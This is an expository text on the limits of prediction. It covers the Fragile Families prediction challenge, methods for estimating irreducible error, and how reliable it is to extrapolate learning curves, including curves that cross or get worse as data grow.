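The data came from a study of families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The organizers released 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through interviews with parents, teachers and the children, home visits, and psychological tests. Contestants had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had been evicted or had suffered material hardship, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. They could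 learn from the outcomes for half the families. The organizers used the other half's outcomes for scoring and kept most of them hidden until the contest ended.

Results are given as R², which is 0 for a model no better than predicting the average for everybody and 1 for perfect prediction. Of the 160 teams with valid entries, the best reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organizers also built a simple model with four variables. Three described the mother at the child's birth (race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something close to it, measured at age nine. This model did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many entries.

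The teams used a wide range of techniques but made much the same predictions. For every outcome, the two most dissimilar entries were closer to each other than the best entry was to the truth. Averaging the entries did not substantially improve accuracy. The size of a prediction's error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the technique.

Irreducible error or a shortage of data could explain the limit on accuracy in the contest. Method error is an unlikely explanation, since 160 teams tried to remove it. But all of them learned from the same 2,121 families, so no team could have detected a pattern that takes 100,000 families to find. Their predictions would have been just as similar if such a pattern existed.

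### Why the predictions failed

Some of the organizers later interviewed families to find out what the algorithms had missed. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report 114 interviews with 73 people in 40 families in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They chose many of the children because their grades had turned out far better or worse than the most accurate entry predicted, and the main interviewer did not know which group each child was in.

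Several of the prediction errors came from events after the children were nine. One boy, called Charles in the study, attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. In the term used to measure his grades, he worked in the basement and played video games. His average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, against a prediction of 3.15, and it recovered after his mother ordered him back upstairs. Other errors came from facts that nobody had recorded at the time. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities, but an elderly neighbor got the girl ready for school each morning, and she averaged 3.75 when the algorithm had predicted 3.04. A third group came from crude measurement. Hennessey had answered on the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but that answer didn't show that the two fought physically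 and that her mother sometimes threw her out.

All these are sources of irreducible error, because children with identical records could have had very different grades. Lundberg and colleagues call the rest learning error, which includes both reducible error and method error. They expect it to be large too. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000 and combined them only in pairs, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from data on about two thousand children.

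The interviews show how predictions can fail, but they are weaker evidence of how much each cause matters. People explain their lives with hindsight, and a father's death or a kind neighbor may have had less effect than the family believes. The researchers also did not try to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and how much is learnable, although they say such estimates would be valuable. The 0.2 is therefore what good teams achieved with those data, and the true ceiling could be higher.

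### Would richer inputs move the cap?

Error is irreducible only for a given set of inputs, so better inputs might have improved the contest's predictions. The organizers had withheld genetic and geographic information for privacy reasons. They also used no information about the children's circumstances between the ages of nine and 15, during which Charles moved to the basement.

Adding a variable can lower the irreducible error but raise the reducible error, because the learner has more to work out from the same number of cases. If the mole classifier's developer adds each patient's medical history but still has only 20,000 patients, accuracy may fall at first. So when someone promises that "more data" will help, it matters whether they mean more cases, more facts about each case, or both.

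The Netherlands is an unusually good place to try both because its government keeps linked records on the whole population. Contestants in the Predicting Fertility challenge had to predict which people aged 18 to 45 in 2020 would have a child in the following three years (LISS Data Archive, *Predicting Fertility (PreFer) data challenge*). They could use the national registers or a much smaller survey that also covered topics such as whether people intended to have children. Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data?*, report that more than 150 people took part and submitted over 70 models. Accuracy was modest with both sources. Predictions from the survey were slightly better than those from the registers, and combining the best model from each improved accuracy slightly more.

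Richer inputs improved the score, but not by much. The result also weakens the argument that social scientists predict poorly because they have too few cases, since the registers cover an entire country. The best models still fell short of the limit that chance in conception and pregnancy would impose, and Sivak and Stulp cannot say whether missing inputs or imperfect methods explain the remaining gap. They suspect that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.

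Some evidence suggests that methods could still extract more from the registers. In *Language Models for Predicting Life Outcomes*, Satish, Hafner and colleagues (2026) turned the records of six million Dutch people into written life stories and trained a language model on them to predict births. The model beat a simple demographic benchmark, and it improved when the stories also included predictions from a more conventional model that had used the same kind of records in table form. Those predictions should not have helped if the language model had already extracted everything the records contained.

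### Estimating the irreducible error directly

Developers often look for a ceiling by fitting a curve to a learner's early scores, which estimates the limit of that one learner's performance. Irreducible error is a property of the task, and in principle one can estimate it without training anything.

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022) start from soft labels, the probabilities that a case belongs to each class, in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* If 70% of moles that look exactly alike are harmless, the best possible answer for them is "harmless", which is wrong 30% of the time. For two classes, the irreducible error is the average of the smaller probability over all cases. If nine tenths of the mole photographs are completely clear and the other tenth are 70–30 cases, the irreducible error is a tenth of 30%, or 3%.

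This calculation needs neither a model nor the photographs, which is useful when medical records are private. With correct probabilities for 10,000 randomly chosen cases, the estimate will be within 0.7 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time.

The correct probabilities are unknown in practice, so Ishida and colleagues used disagreement between people instead. They worked with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. Other researchers had already asked about 50 people to classify each of its test images. If 40 of 50 people said "bird", the image's soft label for bird was 0.8. Ishida and colleagues merged the ten categories into two in four different ways and estimated the irreducible error for each. Then they compared these estimates with the errors of actual networks.

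One network, a Vision Transformer, beat the supposed best possible score in all four versions. The team first suspected that it had in effect already seen the test images, so they tried it on a newly collected test set. Its error rose but remained below the estimate. The more convincing explanation was that the official labels drew on more information than the tiny images show. The makers of CIFAR-10 had found the pictures by searching the internet for words such as "frog" and had then shrunk them. The 50 people saw only the shrunken versions and were often unsure. Their disagreement measured how hard the blurry pictures are for people, so it overestimated the lowest error a network could reach.

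When the team scored the network against labels drawn at random from the 50 votes, its error equaled or slightly exceeded the estimate, so they inferred that it had reached or nearly reached the irreducible error for that version of the data. This conclusion is sound for predicting which label a randomly chosen person will give, but it is little evidence of how well a network can recognize frogs.

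### How such estimates go wrong

Estimating the ceiling from human disagreement can also make it look too high. If every dermatologist confidently mistakes the same rare melanoma for a harmless mole, they agree perfectly, and the estimated uncertainty is zero. Small panels cause a similar problem. If three doctors independently judge a photograph that is truly a 50–50 case, they will be unanimous a quarter of the time, giving an estimated error of zero, and will otherwise split two to one, giving an estimate of one third. The average estimate is 25% instead of 50%. With only one doctor per photograph, the estimate would always be zero.

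Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, showed that this bias shrinks faster as the panel grows when most cases are clear than when many are near 50–50. For the two-class version of CIFAR-10, they showed that panels of about 50 keep it below 0.3 points. Earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 56 points, which would have made the estimate worthless.

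Ushio and colleagues also proved that when the probabilities are distorted, as when raters are too cautious, calibrating them is not enough to guarantee an accurate estimate of the irreducible error. Calibration adjusts the probabilities until they match the observed frequencies, so that 70% of the cases rated 70% likely to be harmless are harmless. In a task with two equally common classes that a good classifier could separate perfectly, a rater who says "50%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but the resulting estimate of the irreducible error is 50% when the true value is zero.

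Their solution requires only that the raters rank the cases correctly, from least to most likely to be melanoma, and that each case have one true label. Isotonic calibration then keeps the order but replaces the raters' stated probabilities with the never-decreasing sequence that best fits the true labels. On CIFAR-10, this gave a far more reasonable estimate than the raw votes had. But ranking the cases correctly is still hard. If a network can detect a sign of melanoma that no dermatologist knows about, the dermatologists will rank some cases wrongly, and a limit of human perception will again appear in the estimate as a limit on what the photograph shows.

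Nobody knows the true irreducible error on real data, so estimates of it can't be checked directly. A test called FeeBee instead adds a known amount of label noise and checks whether the estimate changes as it should. If the irreducible error of the mole task is 3% and a tenth of the labels are flipped at random, it must rise to 12.4%. An estimator whose figure does not rise as expected is faulty. By this test, isotonic calibration was among the better choices on most of the datasets that Ushio and colleagues tried, while another standard calibration method did much worse on several. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because an estimator can respond correctly to added noise and still have started from the wrong figure.

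A ceiling's usefulness also depends on the score. In a clinic where 2% of moles are melanomas, a program that labels every mole harmless is 98% accurate, so doctors learn almost nothing from a ceiling on accuracy. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extend the method to two scores on which such a program does poorly. One is the average of the error rates on melanomas and on harmless moles, and the other is how often a classifier ranks a melanoma above a harmless mole.

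Without soft labels, we have to estimate the irreducible error from the cases and their outcomes. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) compares several techniques that infer from this data how far the classes overlap. A classic result is that, with unlimited data, a nearest-neighbor learner's error is at most twice the irreducible error, so half the learner's error is a lower bound. In the toy problem, the learner's error approaches 33.3%, which means no rule can err less than 16.7% of the time. The true minimum is 25%, so the bound is correct but loose.

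Anderson and Bjarnadottir (2024), in *As good as it gets?*, estimate the limit on a model's accuracy by looking for similar cases with different outcomes. If two students have identical records and one later earns $90,000 and the other $50,000, any model must predict the same salary for both and will miss by at least $20,000 on average. They imagine a model that knows every outcome but has to give similar cases similar predictions, and calculate the smallest error it could make. On simulated and real data, this bound was usually within 10% of the true model's performance, though they offer no guarantee.

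It is difficult to decide which cases count as similar. If only identical cases count, a dataset of unique records appears to have no irreducible error. Hardly any two families in the Fragile Families study would have matched on all 12,942 variables. If the definition is too loose, the method gives the same prediction to cases that a good model could have told apart, and so underestimates the ceiling.

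A working system's accuracy gives a firmer bound on irreducible error than experts' disagreement does, but only an upper bound. If a classifier gets 88% right on a large, fresh and correctly labeled test, the irreducible error can be no more than about 12%. Even if many teams fail to beat 88%, that doesn't prove that higher accuracy is impossible.

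## Extrapolating a learning curve from its early part

If every learner's error fell along a curve of known shape, developers could calculate the best accuracy it could reach from a few early scores. This is the best argument that early results predict how good a system will become, but it applies to a fixed learner that receives more data, not to its successors.

The shape that researchers use most often is the **power law with offset**:

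E(n) = a + b·n^(−c)

E(n) is the error rate on new cases after n training examples. The first parameter, a, is the final error, which the learner approaches as its data grow without bound. It includes both method error and irreducible error, which can't be separated using the curve alone. The rest of the formula is the reducible error. Its size depends on b, and c determines how quickly it shrinks: each doubling of the data multiplies it by 2^(−c). Halving the reducible error takes twice as much data if c is 1, four times as much if c is 0.5, and about 20,000 times as much if c is 0.07.

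The mole classifier's error rates of 30%, 24% and 20% fit this formula with c at about 0.585 and a final error of 12%. This is the earlier case in which each doubling raises accuracy by two thirds as much as the last, toward a limit of 88%. Three scores are enough to fit the formula because it has three unknowns.

However, the calculation is very sensitive to errors in the scores. If the classifier had scored 79% instead of 80% with the largest training set, its estimated ceiling would have been 82%, and if it had scored 81%, the estimate would have been an impossible 106%. Chance alone can easily shift a measured score by one percentage point.

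### Three systems with the same early score

Suppose that three systems all have an error rate of 20% after 1,000 examples, but follow different curves from there.

| System | Error after n examples | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 + 0.18(n/1000)^(−0.5) | 20% | 11.0% | 6.5% | 3.8% | 2% |
| B | 0.17 + 0.03(n/1000)^(−0.5) | 20% | 18.5% | 17.8% | 17.3% | 17% |
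| C | 0.02 + 0.18(n/1000)^(−0.07) | 20% | 18.3% | 16.8% | 15.0% | 2% |

Dividing n by 1,000 makes b the reducible error at 1,000 examples, which is 18 points for A and C but 3 for B. The score at that size doesn't reveal this difference. A second score, at 4,000 examples, shows that A is learning fast, but B and C are still less than 0.2 points apart. B has little left to learn, while C has a lot left and learns it slowly. A developer trying to tell whether a system was B or C would need a test of more than 200,000 cases for the difference in scores to reach two standard errors.

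A third score helps more, because a developer can then recognize B by how quickly its gains shrink. When the data grow from 4,000 to 16,000 examples, B gains half as much as it did from the previous quadrupling, while C gains nearly as much as before.

C needs more than 100 million examples to bring its error down to 10%, so its high ceiling may matter little in practice. Someone who thought C was near its limit would be wrong about the limit, but would predict its next few years better than someone who expected it to follow A's curve.

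### Using the training error as well

In 1993, researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories had to decide whether to train a new network for reading handwritten digits on their full database, which would take three weeks. Learning curves can cross, so the network that did best on a small sample might not do best on the full database. In *Learning Curves*, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues proposed predicting the result partly from the training error, the share of its training examples that a learner gets wrong, which most extrapolations ignore.

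A learner with few examples can fit nearly all of them, so its training error is low, but it does badly on new cases. As examples accumulate it can no longer fit them all, and its training error rises. Meanwhile its test error, the error on new cases, falls. The two errors approach the same final value, one from below and the other from above. In the simplest version of the model they are always equally far from it:

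- test error = a + b·n^(−c)
- training error = a − b·n^(−c)

Their sum is therefore 2a, twice the final error, whatever the number of examples. Their difference is 2b·n^(−c), twice the reducible error. The method has four steps:

1. Train the learner on several medium-sized samples and record both errors each time.
2. Plot the logarithms of the sum and of the difference against the logarithm of the number of examples.
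3. Draw a straight line through each set of points. The height of the flat line for the sum gives a, and the sloping line for the difference gives b and c.
4. Put these three numbers into the formula to predict the error on the full database.

Suppose the mole classifier mislabels 20% of new photographs and 4% of its training photographs. Its final error should be the average of the two, 12%. This estimate needs results from only one training set size, while the estimate from test scores alone needed three and depended on small differences between the scores.

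The method's weakness is its assumption that the training and test errors are equally far from the final value. This can hold only when there are plenty of data. With 5,000 photographs, the mole classifier's test error is 18 points above its final error, so the training error would have to be −6%, which is impossible. For some learners the assumption never holds. The one-nearest-neighbor learner stores its examples and makes no mistakes on them, so in the noisy toy problem half the sum of the two errors approaches 16.7%, while the final error is 33.3%. A modern network large enough to memorize its training set has the same problem. Viering and Loog review theoretical results, for a different measure of error, that support the assumption for two standard ways of fitting a model. In a third way, the learner picks a model at random, favoring those that explain the data well, and its training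 error is already at the final value.

Cortes and colleagues allowed the two distances to differ in size, as long as they shrink at the same rate. The logarithm of the difference between the errors then still falls along a straight line, and a weighted sum of the errors stays constant.

The method did well in their tests. For a simple classifier that separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9, errors measured with up to 2,560 training examples closely predicted the errors with up to 15,360. The more realistic test used the new network, an enlarged version of one called LeNet. After training it on three smaller sets, the largest with 12,000 digits, they predicted that training on all 60,000 would bring its error below half that of the original LeNet. The error they measured after the full training agreed well with the prediction. This shows that the method can work, but a single fivefold extrapolation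 for one network is too little evidence to tell how often it does.

Cortes and colleagues also noticed that harder tasks were learned more slowly: across three tasks, the higher the final error, the smaller the exponent c. If this were true in general, a poor early score would be a bad sign for two reasons, since more of the error would be permanent and the rest would shrink more slowly. Systems like C, which learn slowly but end up excellent, would be rare. But no theory at the time predicted the link, and three tasks is a very small sample. Viering and Loog cite two other studies that point the same way and call most results of this kind preliminary.

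### How fast errors fall in different fields

A developer who already knew c would have only two unknowns left. For system B, a developer who knew that c is 0.5 could calculate the final error of 17% from the first two scores. Could the developer learn c from other systems that do the same job?

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues measured learning curves in four fields. They trained networks on larger and larger portions of each dataset, roughly doubling the size each time, and looked for the best model size for each portion. Each curve therefore describes a training procedure that lets the model grow with the data. Error fell along a power law in every field, usually with an exponent between 0.07 and 0.35, whereas earlier theory had mostly predicted 0.5 or 1.

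| Task | Exponent c | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | about 36,000 times as much |
| Predicting the next character | 0.094 | about 1,600 times |
| Translating German into English | 0.128 | about 225 times |
| Recognizing speech | 0.30 | about 10 times |
| Naming the object in a photograph | 0.31 | about 9 times |
| The same, with five guesses allowed | 0.49 | about 4 times |

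For the first two tasks, "error" means the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The last two rows come from the same task, so the exponent depends partly on the scoring rule.

Within a field, the exponent c hardly changed. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, although some designs were more accurate than others at every size. This supports using the value of c from earlier systems, but only if they did the same task and were scored the same way.

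These curves contain much less information about the ceiling. No real task in the study reached the region where error levels off, and for the growing models Hestness and colleagues fitted power laws without an offset, which always approach zero error. A curve of this kind through system B's first two scores has an exponent of 0.056, which makes B look like a very slow learner with no limit when it is a faster one that has almost reached its limit. Some of the small exponents in the table could also be the result of fitting a curve that leaves out a final error. Viering and Loog also criticize the study for not comparing rival formulas. They mention another study that included an offset and found exponents of 0.3 to 0.7.

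When model size was held fixed, a speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million parameters stopped at around 860 hours. A model with 87 million parameters stayed close to the trend for much longer. A developer who had tested only the smallest model could easily have mistaken its limit for the limit of the whole approach.

Very early scores can also come from before the power law begins. With fewer than about 25 photographs for each of 1,000 categories, the image networks did little better than guessing. At that stage, neither the score nor the slope of the curve helps much in predicting later accuracy.

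### Rival formulas

The power law with offset is one of 14 formulas in Viering and Loog's table, and different formulas can imply different ceilings for the same scores. An exponential curve, E(n) = a + b·e^(−kn), can pass exactly through the mole classifier's three error rates, but it levels off at 81% accuracy, seven points below the power law's ceiling. At 40,000 photographs, the exponential curve predicts 81.0% accuracy and the power law predicts 82.7%, so one more score at that point could distinguish them if the test were large enough.

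*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) attributes the shape of the curve to how common the various situations are. If a learner masters each kind of mole the first time it sees one, and there are 1,000 equally common kinds, the share it has yet to master after n examples is e^(−n/1000), which is 37% after 1,000 examples and less than 1% after 5,000. If a few kinds are common and many are rare, the learner soon masters the common ones but waits a long time for each of the rest, and its error follows a power law. Real moles are probably closer to the second case.

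Comparisons of the formulas on real learning curves have had mixed results. The power law with offset often does best, including in studies of decision trees and machine translation that Viering and Loog describe. But in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, an exponential did best more often. At least one formula fitted well in 86 cases, and of those, the exponential was best in 64 and the power law with offset in only 13. That study tested how well the formulas fitted scores already measured, which is a poor test of extrapolation. In probably the largest comparison, some formulas with four parameters did better than others when fitted to enough of the curve.

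The prediction can depend heavily on which formula is fitted and how much of the early data is left out. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained a language model by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They varied only the amount of training, so theirs is a training curve. Fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 processor-hours, a power law with offset predicted that the model would eventually solve 100% of the test problems. Leaving out more of the beginning lowered the prediction to 74%. An S-shaped formula predicted 64.5%, and the actual curve leveled off near 65%. Khatri and colleagues had limited the S-shaped curve's ceiling to between 45% and 80%, so it could not have predicted 100%, but its estimate was well inside that range.

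A developer can deal with the uncertainty by fitting several formulas. Lucas, Acuna and colleagues (2022), in *How Much More Data Do I Need?*, tried four on a range of image tasks. On ImageNet, the predictions diverged widely when the formulas were fitted to results from only a tenth of the photographs. With results from about half the photographs, all four came within six points of the true accuracy. Each formula was nearly always too optimistic or nearly always too pessimistic, so a developer can treat the highest and lowest predictions as rough bounds.

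In *Revisiting Sample Size Determination in Natural Language Understanding*, Chang, Rashid and colleagues (2023) combined three formulas into one. They trained a small language network on 1% to 10% of each of four datasets and predicted its accuracy when trained on 55% to 100%. They highlight an average error of about 0.9 percentage points, which is roughly right for one dataset, a collection of film reviews, where the error was 0.96. On the other three, the error ranged from 1.3 to 2.1 points, which is still good for such a long extrapolation.

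When Chang and colleagues fitted the same combination to as much as half of the data, its predictions got worse on all four datasets, with errors of 3.0 to 7.3 points. A sound method should predict better when it is fitted to more of the curve, so the good predictions from 10% may be partly luck. For example, errors in the three formulas may have happened to cancel out. One of the three also rises without limit, so the combination is poorly suited to estimating a ceiling, even where it predicts the next scores well.

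### Fifty chest X-rays

*How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?* (Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues, 2025), a study of chest X-rays, reports that the slope of the learning curve from 50 labeled cases accurately forecasts the final plateau. This study comes closest to the situation of a developer who has very little data and wants to know how good a medical classifier will become.

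Nechaev and colleagues built classifiers for 21 abnormalities, such as rib fractures and an enlarged heart. Each classifier used one of four networks already trained on other images, and learned only a final layer that turned the network's output into a diagnosis. The training sets contained from 5 to 1,000 X-rays showing the abnormality, with five normal X-rays for each. They repeated every training ten times and scored the classifiers by how often they ranked an abnormal X-ray above a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Then they fitted a power law with an offset to the scores from the small training sets, calculated its slope, and compared the slope with the classifier's later performance.

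That later performance was a measured score, not the plateau of a fitted curve. This strengthens the design, because two numbers from fitted curves might agree only because both came from the same formula. But the score was measured with all the X-rays available for that abnormality, and the design did not ensure that the classifier had stopped improving by then. The study therefore shows that early slopes track later scores, but it supports the claim about plateaus only for classifiers that had leveled off.

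Nechaev and colleagues give the formula for the slope at 50 cases, but their published comparison uses the slope at five, taken from curves fitted to small training sets. The strong correlation across combinations of networks and abnormalities means that the steepness of the early curve was closely related to later performance, but it does not give the size of the error for any one classifier. They measured that error separately, by extending each fitted curve to the full amount of data. On average, the error fell quickly until the fit included 50 to 100 abnormal cases, and fell little after that. They do not report how well the score at 50 cases alone would have predicted the final score, so it is unclear how much the slope added.

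The fitted ceilings deserve less trust, because the fitting procedure required each to lie between 0.8 and 1. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, a classifier built on a general-purpose image network scored only 0.64 with all the available data. Its fitted curve still had to approach a ceiling of at least 0.8, and it implied that the classifier would need more than a million abnormal cases to reach 0.9. The classifier could have been either a slow learner like system C or near its limit like system B, but a fit that excluded ceilings below 0.8 could not have shown the latter.

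The fits could overestimate the performance of good classifiers as well. For the same condition, the curve for a network trained on chest X-rays implied a score of 0.9 after 67 abnormal cases, but the measured score with all the data was 0.81.

### When extrapolation works

The successful forecasts had several conditions in common, the first being that the learner stayed the same. At Bell Laboratories, the original LeNet's learning curve could not have predicted the error of the enlarged version, so Cortes and colleagues had to train the enlarged version on training sets of three sizes to get a curve for it.

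The data must also keep coming from the same source. Hestness and colleagues shuffled each dataset before dividing it, so that even the smallest portion resembled the whole. The mole classifier's developers can shuffle the 20,000 photographs they have, but not the ones they will receive after release. If the first 20,000 came from specialist clinics and the next 20,000 come from patients' phones, the original curve may not predict the error or how fast it falls.

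A forecast also needs scores at several sizes, preferably far apart, and even then it becomes unreliable far beyond the largest. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied scaling laws, which extend the power law with offset to model size as well as data. On artificial data, they found two curves that fitted to within 1% of the best fit. At 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the curves' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed 75-fold. On four real sets of training runs, the estimates from curves that fitted at least as well as the one chosen by the standard method differed between 14-fold and 146-fold.

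The final error is the hardest part of the curve to estimate. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to small language models and successfully extrapolated them across about a tenfold increase in scale. When they repeated the estimate with fresh sets of training runs, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different final errors. They concluded that such estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to level off. This seriously weakens the argument that early results predict how good a system will become, because a developer can estimate the final error well only when the system is already close to it.

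Early scores may still provide a lower bound on how good a system will become. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) fits leveling-off curves to the progress of models that learn to plan more and more steps ahead. The data determined the lowest plausible ceiling well, but the highest plausible ceiling was very uncertain for the two models furthest from leveling off.

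It is more honest to predict a range than a single curve. *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) predicts a range for classifiers with small pilot datasets. In *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Adriaensen, Rakotoarison and colleagues do the same for training curves. They trained a network on millions of artificial curves that mix three formulas, and it gives a probability for each possible later accuracy. A developer can use these probabilities to abandon an unpromising training run without knowing precisely how accurate the model could become. When Adriaensen and colleagues abandoned such runs early, the search for a good model was two to six times faster on 45 of 53 datasets.

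The last condition is that developers tune the system separately for each training set size. Before training, they choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the system adjusts itself at each step. The best settings for 20,000 examples may work badly for 1,000. If developers tune only on the largest set, the system does worse than it should on the smaller ones. The curve then looks too steep, and the forecast can be far too optimistic.

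In *Predicting accuracy on large datasets from smaller pilot data*, Johnson, Anderson and colleagues (2018) measured how tuning affects extrapolation, using a program that sorts documents by topic or opinion. They tried more than 1,000 combinations of settings at each of 13 dataset sizes. When they extrapolated from a tenth of the data, the predicted error rate was typically off by 15% of its true value if they had tuned the settings only once, and by 10% if they had tuned them at every size. For the small language models of Lourie and colleagues, tuning mattered more than any other part of the procedure. They saw no regular curve with 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one.

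Bad training settings can also make a later slowdown harder to predict. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), curves fitted to a model's loss over its first 120 billion tokens (fragments of text) closely predicted its loss at 200 billion for three of four learning rates. The fourth rate was much too low, and the model learned so slowly that its loss was still falling steeply at 120 billion tokens. The fitted curve did not predict that the loss would later flatten.

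The formulas still assume a smooth curve, and *LCDB 1.1* (2025) confirms experimentally that they fit much less well when a learner gets worse with more data. Developers can at least check a forecast before relying on it. For the mole classifier, they could set aside the score from 20,000 photographs, train on more sets of fewer than 10,000, and see whether a curve fitted to the remaining scores predicts the one set aside. If it doesn't, they have no reason to trust the curve's forecast for 320,000. If it does, that forecast is still uncertain, because they have tested the curve over only one doubling of the data and 320,000 is four doublings further on.

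## When learning curves cross, stall or jump

Extrapolating from a learner's past accuracy is unreliable when the trend changes, as it does for many learners. Some lose their lead over another learner or get worse with more data, and others show no progress for a long time and then improve abruptly.

Predicting which of two learners will do better should at least be easier than predicting how good either will become. Suppose the makers of the mole classifier try two learners on 1,000 photographs, and one is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Can they safely drop the second?

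### Learners that start behind and finish ahead

Perlich, Provost and Simonoff (2003), in *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression*, compared two standard learners, logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 real datasets of about a thousand to two million examples. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the inputs, and each result determines the next test. Perlich and colleagues trained both learners on increasingly large samples from each dataset.

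The two learning curves crossed on 15 of the 36 datasets. On another 14, one learner was ahead at every sample size, and on the other seven there was no clear winner or the winner depended on the score. So among the 29 datasets with a clear pattern, the learner that was behind on small samples finished ahead about half the time. The tree was the learner that started behind and finished ahead in 11 of the 15 crossings.

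Some crossings came late. On a set of patent records, the tree overtook logistic regression only after more than 100,000 examples. The crossing point also depended on how performance was measured. On census data, the tree became more accurate than logistic regression at around 10,000 examples, but at 40,000 it was still worse at ranking cases by probability.

When learning curves cross, it is easy to reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Perlich and colleagues calculated what a researcher would have found by comparing trees with logistic regression at only one training size per dataset. At the sizes that most favored trees, trees would have won on accuracy 22 times, tied 13 times and lost once. At the sizes that most favored logistic regression, trees would have won eight times, tied 14 times and lost 14 times.

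An earlier study compared trees with another simple learner and found that one learner led throughout on eight of nine datasets. Its author thought it clear that most of the curves would not cross even with much more data. Viering and Loog report the reply that the datasets may have been too small for the curves to reach their crossing points. They also mention a claim that the curves of deep networks do not cross, which fits the finding of Hestness and colleagues that different network designs improve at nearly the same rate.

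### Why flexible learners need more data

Logistic regression can only add up the evidence from each feature. It can learn that large moles and irregular moles are more suspicious, but it cannot learn that size matters only when the border is irregular unless a developer adds a feature that combines the two. A decision tree can learn this by checking the border first and then the size. With enough checks, it can approximate almost any rule.

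This flexibility makes the tree less reliable when examples are scarce. Each question divides the examples into smaller groups, so the later questions may depend on only a handful of photographs. If the three melanomas in one group all happen to come from patients' left arms, the tree may treat the left arm as a warning sign. A different sample would have produced a different tree. Statisticians say that the tree has higher variance and lower bias than logistic regression.

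In terms of the mole classifier's errors, the flexible learner starts with a large reducible error but has little method error. The simple learner has the opposite problem. Two imaginary learners that follow the power law with offset show how the lead can change:

| Learner | Error after n examples | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.15 + 0.05(n/1000)^(−0.5) | 20% | 17.5% | 16.3% | 15.5% | 15% |
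| Flexible | 0.05 + 0.25(n/1000)^(−0.5) | 30% | 17.5% | 11.3% | 7.5% | 5% |

A developer who dropped the flexible learner after 1,000 photographs would have thrown away the one with less than half the error at 100,000.

Flexible learners do not always become the most accurate, even with more data. If the inputs say little about the answer, a tree keeps finding patterns in the noise. Perlich and colleagues divided their datasets by how well the best learner could rank the cases. At the largest training size, trees were more accurate than logistic regression on 19 of the 21 datasets whose classes were easy to separate. Among the hard-to-separate datasets where the results differed enough to compare, logistic regression was more accurate on six, tied on two and less accurate on two. Separability predicted the more accurate learner better than early rank did, but Perlich and colleagues measured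 it with all the data, which a developer doesn't have at the start. The trees were also still improving on nearly every dataset, so some tasks that looked hard may have needed more examples.

Curves can cross even when the learners are equally flexible. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, which draws the same kind of straight boundary between classes. Naive Bayes assumes that the inputs are unrelated within each class. Among melanomas, for example, a large mole would be no more likely than a small one to have an irregular border. The assumption is usually false, but it lets naive Bayes handle each input separately, which takes few examples.

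Ng and Jordan proved that, with unlimited data, logistic regression is at least as accurate as naive Bayes. But naive Bayes can get close to its own limit with fewer examples. If enough of the inputs carry information about the class, the number it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, while the number logistic regression needs may grow in proportion to the inputs. Going from 100 inputs to 10,000 would then double the number of examples for naive Bayes but multiply it by 100 for logistic regression. A learner that makes a strong assumption, as naive Bayes does, can therefore be more accurate at first but less accurate once there is enough data. According to Viering and Loog, the two curves crossed on seven of the 15 datasets in Ng and Jordan's experiments.

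### Learners that get worse with more data

*LCDB 1.1* is a database of learning curves for 28 learners and 265 datasets, with a focus on data in tables. It trained each learner on eight training-set sizes per doubling of the data and repeated each training run 25 times, which took about 600,000 hours of processor time. It calls a curve ill-behaved if the error rose significantly from any size to a larger one, or if the gains from adding data grew when they should have shrunk.

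On a carefully chosen group of 72 datasets, 14.3% of the curves were ill-behaved. The figure was 8.1% in an earlier version of the database, which covered a quarter as many sizes and so missed many short irregularities. The statistical test could wrongly flag up to 5% of curves, so chance alone doesn't explain the 14.3%.

The share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees, which is no more than chance could produce, to 58.1% for one type of support vector machine, a standard classifier. It was 5.3% for logistic regression and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks. A developer therefore has good reason to expect a smooth curve from a decision tree, but not from every learner. Rescaling every input in the database to the same average and spread, a routine step, largely removed the perceptrons' irregularities, but the share across all learners fell only to 11.2%.

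They used each learner's default settings, so it is unclear how many irregularities would survive careful tuning.

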